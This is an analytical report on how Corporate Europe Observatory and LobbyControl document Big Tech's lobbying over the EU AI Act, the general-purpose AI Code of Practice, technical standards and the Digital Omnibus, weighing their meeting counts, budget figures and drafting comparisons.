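# Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's proposals to limit Big Tech's influence on EU AI rules

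## The two campaign groups, the EU rules they target and what they demand

Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, and LobbyControl, in Germany, are campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying. Since 2023 they have argued, together and separately, that the largest technology companies had too much say in the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence. They use "Big Tech" to mean mainly Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The main rules are in the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and places more duties on companies whose AI systems pose more risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields like education, employment and the courts.

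The groups worry about capture, where rules come to serve the companies they should bind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares this worry on paper. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, quotes 2021 guidelines in which the Commission tells officials to consult widely to avoid capture.

### The groups and their reports

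Corporate Europe Observatory dates from 1997, according to the Sigrid Rausing Trust, one of its funders. The group refuses money from companies and EU institutions and is funded by foundation grants and individual donations. Its *Who we are* page lists the grants for 2024, including €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, €129,570 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe and €70,167 from Reset. Reset's declared goal is to stop Big Tech companies "from profiting off public harm", so at least one funder itself campaigns against the companies the group investigates. That is a reason to check the group's methods, though it does not make a leaked lobbying paper less genuine. LobbyControl does similar work, and the two groups jointly run LobbyFacts, a website on EU lobbying that carries an appeal for donations to both.

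The two groups publish only some of their work together. They produced a 2021 study of lobbying budgets jointly (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high*, 2021). Corporate Europe Observatory alone published the first big report on the AI Act, *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), as well as "Byte by byte" (November 2023) and *Bias baked in* (2025), on technical standards. The groups worked together again on *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), about the rules for the most advanced models, and on a January 2026 analysis of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) credits that analysis to both groups.

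### Three routes to a rule

The most familiar route for lobbying is the law itself. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each agreed changes, and negotiators from the three institutions then worked out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. In Parliament, a few members called rapporteurs steer each proposal, but an assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers do the drafting, which is why good lobbyists go to them. The resulting law binds every company that puts an AI system on the EU market. The Commission reopened this route in November 2025 when it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

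For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the legislators left much of the detail to the Code of Practice. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it from September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could comment in plenaries and workshops, as Euronews (2025) reported. The companies that develop such models, the "model providers", also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The Code came out in July 2025 and had to be approved by the Commission and the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Because the Code would be worth little without the large providers' signatures, they have leverage that they lack in ordinary law-making.

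Harmonised standards, the third route, matter most for high-risk systems. Since 1985 many EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements", with technical standards supplying the detail. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the official who investigates maladministration by EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to a European standards body. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, in 2023, and it revised the request in 2025.
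2. A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials have observer status there; they advise on the law but neither draft nor vote.
3. Interested parties can comment in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities presume that a product complies with the law if the company follows the standard (the "presumption of conformity"). Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it sent its reply.

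Private organisations write harmonised standards. Following them is voluntary, but in practice it can be the only way to prove compliance, as the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the September 2025 letter that opened an inquiry into the AI standards. The letter also cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law".

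That has been true of toys and medical devices for decades, but the subject matter is new. A standard can fix how flammable a toy may be, but the AI Act also requires, for example, that the remaining risk a system poses to fundamental rights be "acceptable", and someone has to decide how much bias that allows. Four EU-funded organisations represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in these discussions. People in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after the part of the EU standardisation regulation that provides for them. Corporate Europe Observatory stresses that they have no vote.

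### Formal requests

The most exact demands concern standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was neglecting its duty to keep the process open and balanced. It proposed rules modelled on those for the Commission's expert groups, the panels of outsiders that advise on policy. The European Commission quotes four specific requests from the complaint. In substance they are:

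- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants declare their interests publicly and name the clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents of the technical committees and their working groups should be public.
- The Commission should further improve the balance of societal interests in standard-setting.

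Anyone could check whether the Commission had met the first three demands, but the fourth has no quota or threshold, so the two sides could argue indefinitely over whether it had been met. All four are addressed to the Commission, although CEN and CENELEC hold the documents and set their own rules of procedure.

The other formal request concerns contractors. In June 2025 the two groups announced a joint complaint to the Ombudsman that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code of Practice had conflicts of interest, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. This demand needs no new law, because the EU's Financial Regulation already requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could impair its impartiality. The dispute is over when a business tie becomes a conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management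 whom the groups consulted for *Coded for Privileged Access*, thought that ties to technology firms are not automatically conflicts and that the Commission has wide discretion, but he still considered the arrangement politically problematic.

### Campaign statements

The groups' broader demands are much less specific. In early 2023 they launched a petition for open trilogues, which Corporate Europe Observatory advertised alongside its report on the AI Act. They also want fuller disclosure of lobby meetings. Schyns complained that only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, their counterparts from other party groups, had to report meetings, that assistants were exempt, and that the Council offered no comparable data.

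Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, also said in the press release for "Byte by byte" that "it is time to restrict Big Tech's access to the EU institutions." The joint report of April 2025 ends similarly, claiming that Big Tech "cannot be seen as just another stakeholder" and urging the Commission to stand firm. These statements work as slogans, but they don't specify which companies, officials or kinds of contact a restriction would cover, so an official who fully agreed with them would not know how to act on them.

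In the press release *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Vranken went further than any of the requests, calling it "deeply problematic" that the Commission had delegated public policy on AI to a private body at all. If that is right, publishing a list of JTC 21's members would not solve the problem, because people without a public mandate would still be deciding questions of fundamental rights. The formal complaint, however, accepts the delegation and asks for better conditions.

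### The tobacco precedent

The closest thing to a model for restricted access is the treatment of the tobacco industry. Vranken wrote in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece from late 2023, that health officials had eventually shut the industry out of lobbying and that the EU should now restrict Big Tech in the same way.

The tobacco rules are somewhat milder than that. They rest on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty to which the EU is a party. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines to the article advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and to do so openly. They also advise governments to keep industry employees off bodies that set tobacco policy. Officials can therefore still meet the industry,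 within limits that depend on enforcement. Corporate Europe Observatory has welcomed tighter EU enforcement but warned of possible loopholes.

If such rules applied to AI, the Commission could still question Google about a model's safety tests, provided it kept a public record. The rules would probably prevent days like the one Vranken describes, when Google's chief executive met three commissioners. Separate workshops for model providers would need a justification and published minutes. If JTC 21 counted as a policy-making body, company employees would have to leave it, which is far more than Corporate Europe Observatory asks for in its complaint.

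The analogy with tobacco is weak in several places. The tobacco guidelines are based on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable, whereas the AI Act allows companies to sell most AI systems if they take precautions. Regulators also depend on developers to explain how a model works, so an exception for "necessary" contact would allow a great deal of contact. Microsoft and Amazon sell software and cloud services to governments, and talks about those contracts could easily turn to AI policy. A rule aimed at Big Tech would also miss some effective lobbyists. According to Vranken's own article, the French start-up Mistral AI, through its head of EU relations, played a key role in turning the French government against regulating the most advanced models.

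Officials may treat one industry differently from other interested parties when its record justifies it, and that principle does carry over. The duty to meet openly would be easy to copy and overlaps with what the groups already request.

### Existing disclosure rules

Some of the disclosure the groups want is already required. Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of Commission departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. A Commission decision of December 2024 extended this duty to all staff in management posts. That includes heads of unit at the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, but not the policy officers under them. Parliament has narrowed the gap that Schyns criticised. Since a reform in September 2023, all members, not only those in charge of a file, have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists. These EU rules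 do not cover officials in national capitals, who prepare their governments' positions in the Council.

The system is based on the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. Under a 2021 agreement between the three institutions, lobbyists must register before meeting commissioners and senior officials. They declare their lobbying costs as a range, their staff, and the EU laws they try to influence, and consultancies must also name their clients. Lobbyists supply this information themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory's request about consultants on JTC 21 would extend the client rule to standard-setting, where it does not currently apply.

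The expert-group rules, which the Commission adopted in 2016, go further. The Commission must publish each group's members, agendas, minutes and submissions, and must aim for a balance of interests. Experts appointed in a personal capacity must declare their interests and act independently, while organisations may openly represent an interest. In its reply to the complaint, the Commission called the rules "unsuitable" for standard-setting because experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which AI companies could not do. But Schyns reported that nearly half of the 52 experts in the Commission's own high-level group on AI, set up in 2018, represented businesses, including Google and IBM, so the rules evidently leave room for industry. The group also poses a problem for Corporate Europe Observatory, which criticised it as dominated by industry, because expert-group rules would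 show who takes part without guaranteeing a different mix of people.

The requirements for ordinary consultations may get looser. The Commission is revising its guidelines. Kergueno and colleagues found in October 2026 that the revision sets no transparency, balance or registration requirements for targeted consultations, to which the Commission invites selected participants.

When the groups think the Commission has broken such rules, they can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can question an institution and inspect its files, including confidential ones. In the standards case, Anjinho sent thirteen questions and requested six sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, as the environmental law group ClientEarth points out. Anjinho closed the standards case on 25 November 2026 without finding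 maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho announced a request for more openness, which the Commission can decline.

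## What records of meetings and lobbying budgets show

The two groups take most of the numbers in their case from two public records: the lists of meetings with lobbyists that members of Parliament and senior Commission officials publish, and the budgets that lobbyists declare in the Transparency Register. The meeting lists are more useful for studying lobbying on AI because entries usually give the meeting's subject, while a declared budget covers everything a company lobbies on.

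### Meetings with members of Parliament

For the 2023 report, Schyns used records of 35,287 lobby meetings that Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, had collected by 16 January of that year. Schyns counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or related file mentioned AI in any language, or if it named Parliament's committee on AI. This left 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists, whom Schyns sorted into types using public information. Companies had 391 of these meetings and trade associations had 174, together 56% of the total. Public bodies had 154, civil society 130, and academics and think tanks 127, while 36 remained unclassified. Without the public bodies and the unclassified meetings, the business share is 69%.

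Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the result when it announced 565 business meetings "on the AI Act", in a text that the news site PYMNTS carried. The search included any meeting about AI, and the count goes back to 2019, although the Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory made the same mistake in its press release for the 2023 figures.

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple had at most about 70 of the 565 meetings, or one in eight. Google had 28, more than any other organisation, Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. Amazon and Apple were not in the top ten, where the lowest entry was nine meetings. The European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, and Siemens and Bosch were also in the top ten. Big Tech's full share is somewhat larger because it also lobbies through associations such as DOT Europe, but the overall figure describes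 business as a whole.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* repeated the count on 12 October 2023. MEPs had published 277 meetings on AI since January, of which 185 were with business, or 67% (the group gives 66%). Civil society's share fell from 13% to about a tenth. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, when Parliament's negotiators proposed duties for general-purpose AI. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

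These lists have large gaps. Parliament's September 2023 disclosure reform took effect only in November, after both counts. Until then, only the members in charge of a file had to publish their meetings, so the figures depend heavily on who volunteered. Members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported no meetings on AI, and some members reported theirs only after Schyns contacted them. The Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of the civil society meetings but only 13% of those with industry, while the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group had 61% of the industry meetings. If left-leaning members also reported more diligently, which is plausible but unmeasured, the true business share was higher than 56%. A few members who began reporting more diligently could also have shifted the 2023 total, so the business majority is a more reliable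 finding than the eleven-point rise.

Later data on US companies show a similar party pattern. The European People's Party accounts for 35.6% of these companies' meetings with MEPs, according to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*. Kergueno, of Transparency International EU, told the magazine that committee posts explain part of this, but that companies also choose whom to engage.

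### Access to the top of the Commission

The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with business, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Commissioners and their staff already had to publish their meetings, so this record should be much more complete than Parliament's. The count is the groups' best evidence on access to the AI Act negotiations, although it also includes meetings on AI in general.

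The meeting data omit lower-ranking officials, whose meetings the Commission did not yet publish. When managers' meetings became public in 2025, Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* described the group's earlier analyses as covering only "the tip of the iceberg".

Business outnumbers civil society in Brussels on most subjects, so the AI figures need a baseline. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) provides one by counting the organisations in the Transparency Register. The news service Table.media counted the meetings that commissioners' personal staff held on all topics, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote the results in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

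| | Business | NGOs or civil society | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations, 2026 | 47% | 27% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Members of Parliament, AI, 2019–22 | 56% | 13% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Members of Parliament, AI, 2023 | 67% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Commissioners' staff, all topics, 2025 | 69% | 16% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Senior Commission officials, AI, 2023 | 87% | 12% | 7 to 1 |

Meetings on AI do look more lopsided than usual, though the years compared differ. The table can't show whether access was privileged, meaning that some participants got opportunities that others were refused, because the Commission publishes the meetings it holds but not the requests it turns down. Twelve civil society meetings could mean that officials refused dozens of requests, or that few organisations had the staff to ask.

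### The fight over foundation models

Meeting lists also don't show what lobbyists wanted, so *Byte by byte* relies on position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. The papers concern "foundation models", the usual name in 2023 for general-purpose AI models.

In March 2023 Parliament's rapporteurs proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Parliament adopted a milder position in June. Developers of foundation models would have separate duties, including giving an account of foreseeable risks, and developers of models that generate content would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to the lobbying in March. The timing is consistent with that, but the conservative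 member Axel Voss had objected that the original proposal would cover many harmless activities, so it might have failed without the lobbying.

The companies then turned to the member states. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models not placed on the market. Both opposed the copyright disclosure. Meta sent governments a 134-page table comparing its own wording with the three institutions' versions, article by article. Few NGOs could produce anything similar. These papers are much better evidence of what the companies sought than any count of meetings.

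The records are weak evidence for Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Microsoft had insider knowledge of the negotiations. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October argued for regulating only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as clear proof, but Google had argued for much the same thing in early September. Microsoft may have received leaked information, or it may have been repeating an argument that was already going around.

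The outcome was mixed. France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of foundation models that autumn, and Schyns had predicted in February that strict duties were very unlikely. The Act as adopted still regulates the models. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, despite Google's and Microsoft's objections to copyright disclosure, but the Act does not require them to have independent experts test their models. Business had the large majority of recorded meetings throughout, so the meeting counts can't explain why it prevailed on independent testing but not on disclosure.

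### Declared budgets

The groups calculate lobbying spending by adding up what companies and business associations that lobby on digital policy declare in the register. They use the lower end of each declared range, except in the lowest band, where they use the midpoint. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, 2023) and €151 million in October 2025 (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). It grew 16.5% in the first two years and 33.6% in the next two, or about 8% and then 16% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

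Most of the €151 million that headlines called "Big Tech" spending comes from other companies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that is also critical of the industry, puts the five largest companies' spending at just over €35 million in 2025, a little under a quarter of the total. The ten biggest spenders, which include Telefónica, Samsung and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, increased their spending from €40 million to €49 million, so smaller spenders account for about three quarters of the total increase since 2023. But Amazon alone added more than €4 million, and Microsoft and Meta added €2 million each.

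Some of the growth may come from better disclosure. According to Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, the number of registrants rose to 733, partly because AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic arrived and partly because of the December 2024 rules on publishing managers' meetings. If a company had lobbied unregistered for years, its budget would appear as new spending once it registered. How much this matters depends on the number of registrants in 2023, on which the sources differ. The groups' own 2023 release gives 651, while Marinescu gives 565 (by coincidence or mix-up, the same number as Schyns's business meetings). The average budget grew by 19% if 651 is right, but by only 3% if 565 is, in which case nearly all the growth came from additional registrants.

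The number of declared lobbyists, in full-time equivalents, rose from 699 to 890, and spending per lobbyist rose by only about 5%. Most of the increase in spending therefore corresponds to extra lobbyists, whether newly hired or newly declared.

The June 2026 report covers all sectors, but only the 173 companies and associations with plausible budgets of at least €1 million, so its figures do not continue this series. Together they declared €381.75 million. The 23 in technology declared €73 million, more than finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) or chemicals and agribusiness (€46.5 million). Since 2020 the technology total has risen by 58% and the combined total for the other sectors by 47%, so most of technology's growth is in line with a general increase in corporate lobbying.

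The growth rate also depends on which lobbyists are counted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) put the total at €343 million, from 162 lobbyists. The 2026 total is 11% higher, but LobbyControl reports growth of under 8% when it compares the same registrants with a year earlier.

### How much of the money concerns AI

None of these sums can be tied directly to AI, because lobbyists don't have to divide their budgets by subject. The nearest substitute is what meetings were about. Marinescu reports that AI came up in 58 of Big Tech's 146 published meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, or 40%. Data centres and cloud services came up in 23. Applying 40% to the five companies' €35 million would give €14 million a year, but this is only an illustration, since a meeting about AI may cost far more or less to prepare than one about app stores. Applying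 the percentage to the full €151 million would be worse, because that total includes hundreds of companies with different interests.

### Errors in the register

The groups think their totals are too low because companies under-report their spending. Some entries are certainly wrong. For example, the European Biogas Association declares a lobbying budget of less than €100,000 but apparently spends €156,000 on consultants.

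The known errors mostly overstate lobbying budgets, however. After the groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff obtained corrections worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million were additions. The rest were reductions and deleted entries. Because the groups chose which entries to complain about, these corrections don't show whether overstatement or understatement is more common in the register as a whole. The groups also screen for inflated budgets, and removed 16 of 189 entries for this reason in 2026.

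Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have declared their whole budget instead of a lobbying budget. This makes it impossible to compare what businesses and NGOs spend on lobbying, and it leaves think tanks with technology funding out of the totals.

### Replies from companies and the Commission

Nobody who responded to the €151 million figure disputed it, which is unsurprising because it adds up the lobbyists' own declarations. DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, attributed her association's growth to the digitalisation of manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other industries, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Her point is fair and fits the finding that most of the increase came from outside the top ten. Amazon said it engages on issues that matter to its customers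 and sellers, and works with trade associations and think tanks. Meta, Microsoft, Apple and the Commission had not replied by publication. Google and Meta did not answer Schyns in 2023, and Microsoft declined to comment.

Companies also argue that lobbying helps lawmakers understand complex markets, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify officials hearing so little from anyone else.

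### Which disclosures would help

Several of the groups' demands would repair these records.

| Gap | Demand | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| False or implausible budgets | A legally binding register with sanctions | Large, if the register has enough staff to check entries |
| No lobbying budgets for NGOs and think tanks | The same financial data from every registrant | Would close the gap |
| Unknown changes in the final negotiations | Open trilogues | Would show when a text changed, though not who suggested it |

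Lobbying of national governments is harder to regulate at EU level. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts are entirely the member states' responsibility, so each country would need its own rules.

The two most useful disclosures for AI would be lobbying budgets broken down by subject and the meeting requests the Commission refuses. Neither is among these demands, though the 2026 report calls for "more comprehensive disclosure requirements". Lobbyists already list the EU laws they try to influence, so they could also estimate what they spend on each. If the Commission published the requests it refuses, outsiders could check whether civil society was turned away or never asked for a meeting.

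## What lobbying papers and interviews show about the Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared lobbying papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of them confidential, with successive drafts of the Code of Practice to find out whether companies got what they asked for. They also interviewed people who had followed the drafting. Four versions of the Code appeared, in November and December 2024 and in March and July 2025, so changes can be dated fairly closely.

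The named interviewees who described the process came from civil society, think tanks and writers' organisations. None was a chair, a company employee or an AI Office official. Others spoke anonymously, and the Commission did not reply to the groups' questions before publication. The interviews leave a gap because the named interviewees can describe the open meetings well but were not in the closed ones.

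### Access to the drafting

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but invited only the model providers to the separate workshops. Fifteen US companies, including all five Big Tech firms, made up nearly half of the reported invitees, which implies a little over thirty in all. The other 350 or so organisations, including European companies, small firms, academics and civil society groups, could attend only the plenaries and working-group meetings. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the drafts as reflecting views from both the working groups and the provider workshops.

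In the open meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources told the groups that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment, only react with emojis. Applications for speaking slots sometimes closed before participants received the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. The AI Office held a single workshop for civil society, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, recalled officials saying at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

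Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Organisations of other kinds did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one. Up-voting favours the side with more people, but many of the 350 were companies that may have agreed with Google, and without the voting records nobody can say whom the system helped. But the providers had a second channel in which they did not have to compete for votes.

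A regulator has good reasons to question developers separately, since they know the most about their models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Neither point explains why, according to the groups' sources, the AI Office never circulated the workshop minutes it had promised. It could have removed trade secrets from the minutes and let everyone else see which arguments they had to answer.

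Kroet reported that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Complaints continued after the April report. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

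### How discrimination became an optional risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are specific to these models' advanced capabilities and could spread widely and do serious harm. The first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

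The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted a broader entry on discrimination (CDT, 2024). It feared that the words "large-scale" would lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also opposed limiting the entry to "illegal" discrimination, because it is not yet clear exactly how discrimination law applies to this technology.

The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list but added a weaker category of risks that providers need only consider. Google and Microsoft then asked EU governments, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" into the weaker category. The chairs did so in the third draft. Providers would now have to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

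This is the best match in the report because the request was specific and well timed, and the change was exactly the one requested. The identical wording adds less than the groups suggest. It is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but it is not evidence that the chairs listened to them.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives another explanation for the change: a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so a chair who read the definition that way could have dropped discrimination without Google's influence. The Act does not require this reading, since its recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. The companies were arguing that the Code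 went beyond the Act, so they may have persuaded the chairs to adopt the narrow reading.

Eight current and former members of Parliament expressed "great concern" about the third draft of the Code. Civil society organisations warned in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that a Code that included fundamental rights only for information would be unfit as a model for later standards.

The final text goes part of the way back. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

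- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is not one of the systemic risks specified in the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter. But signatories must also compile their own list of possible risks, and the examples they "will draw upon" include non-discrimination. The chapter also names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. If its model contributes to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, it must report this within 15 days of finding out. Google and Microsoft got most of what they wanted, though less than the third draft had given them.

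### Copyright

The industry fought hardest over copyright. In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break". Google and Microsoft objected to a requirement in the early drafts to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others, saying it would reverse the burden of proof.

The chairs softened this duty in the third draft. Signatories would make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether whoever collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated crawlers may copy from a website. They would not have to check individual works.

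The groups also wrongly claim that a ban on copyright-infringing uses became a promise of reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. Peukert and Castets-Renard's copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains both. Signatories must make these efforts and also prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, with an exemption for open-source models. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, likewise describes a shorter text that kept most of the core of the second draft.

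The chairs changed the chapter again before July, mostly in the other direction:

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected by others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure | Weaker |
| Piracy websites | Reasonable efforts to exclude them from crawling | Exclude them | Stricter |
| Opt-outs in formats other than robots.txt | Best efforts to identify and respect them | Identify and respect them, if technically implementable | Mostly stricter |
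| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Proportionate technical safeguards | Probably stricter |
| Open-source models | No duty to prohibit infringing uses | Duty to alert users to the prohibition | Stricter |

Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's guide, also identifies the open-source duty as new. The final Code dropped the measure on third-party data altogether, so the companies got more than the groups had reported in April. The Code does little for authors whose books reached a model through someone else's pirate collection, though they can still sue under ordinary copyright law.

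### The consultants

To support the drafting, the AI Office hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers.

Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Wavestone also won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself "a key partner" of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. All five Big Tech companies are corporate members of CEPS. Each pays between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, or at most €150,000 in total, for access to its task forces and input on its research priorities. The consultancies have a more direct interest, because they earn money when companies adopt generative AI.

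People who dealt with the contractors told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the contractors managed participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising comments from hundreds of organisations gives them real influence over what the chairs notice, but the two groups give no example of a slanted summary.

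Professor Demmke did not consider such ties automatic conflicts of interest, but he told the groups it would be important to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions by the time they turned to the Ombudsman in June 2025.

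The groups had reason to hope that a complaint would work, because an earlier one had. Corporate Europe Observatory's *We won! Commission cancels contract with Google's ally* describes their 2023 complaint about a Commission contract with RBB Economics, a consultancy close to Google. After the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission ended the contract because people might see the resulting study as biased.

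This time the Ombudsman does not appear to have opened an inquiry or published a decision. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the three AI inquiries Anjinho had open in spring 2026, and none concerned the contractors. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that Anjinho opened another in September, into the Commission's choice of AI envoy, to which both groups had objected. The Code was finished a month after the complaint, so a finding now could affect future contracts but not the Code.

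One of the three inquiries concerned the Code's content. A member of Parliament had complained that the Code exempts providers from some of the energy-consumption records the AI Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). Anjinho closed the case in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

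### The Digital Omnibus

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the same method on the Digital Omnibus. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* sets passages of the Commission's proposal next to requests from companies and trade associations. Many of the requests come from public consultation responses, so readers can check them, unlike most of the evidence on the Code. Three of the comparisons concern the AI Act.

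Under the AI Act, a company may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is used in a high-risk field. The system is then exempt from the high-risk rules, but the company must enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed to delete this registration requirement, as the association DOT Europe had requested. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to abolish mandatory registration and the databases altogether.

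The Commission proposed to postpone part of the AI Act by almost a year and a half. DIGITALEUROPE and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for at least twelve months between the publication of standards or guidance and the start of the duties. Meta wanted to go further and pause the Act's implementation and enforcement to make room for "meaningful reforms".

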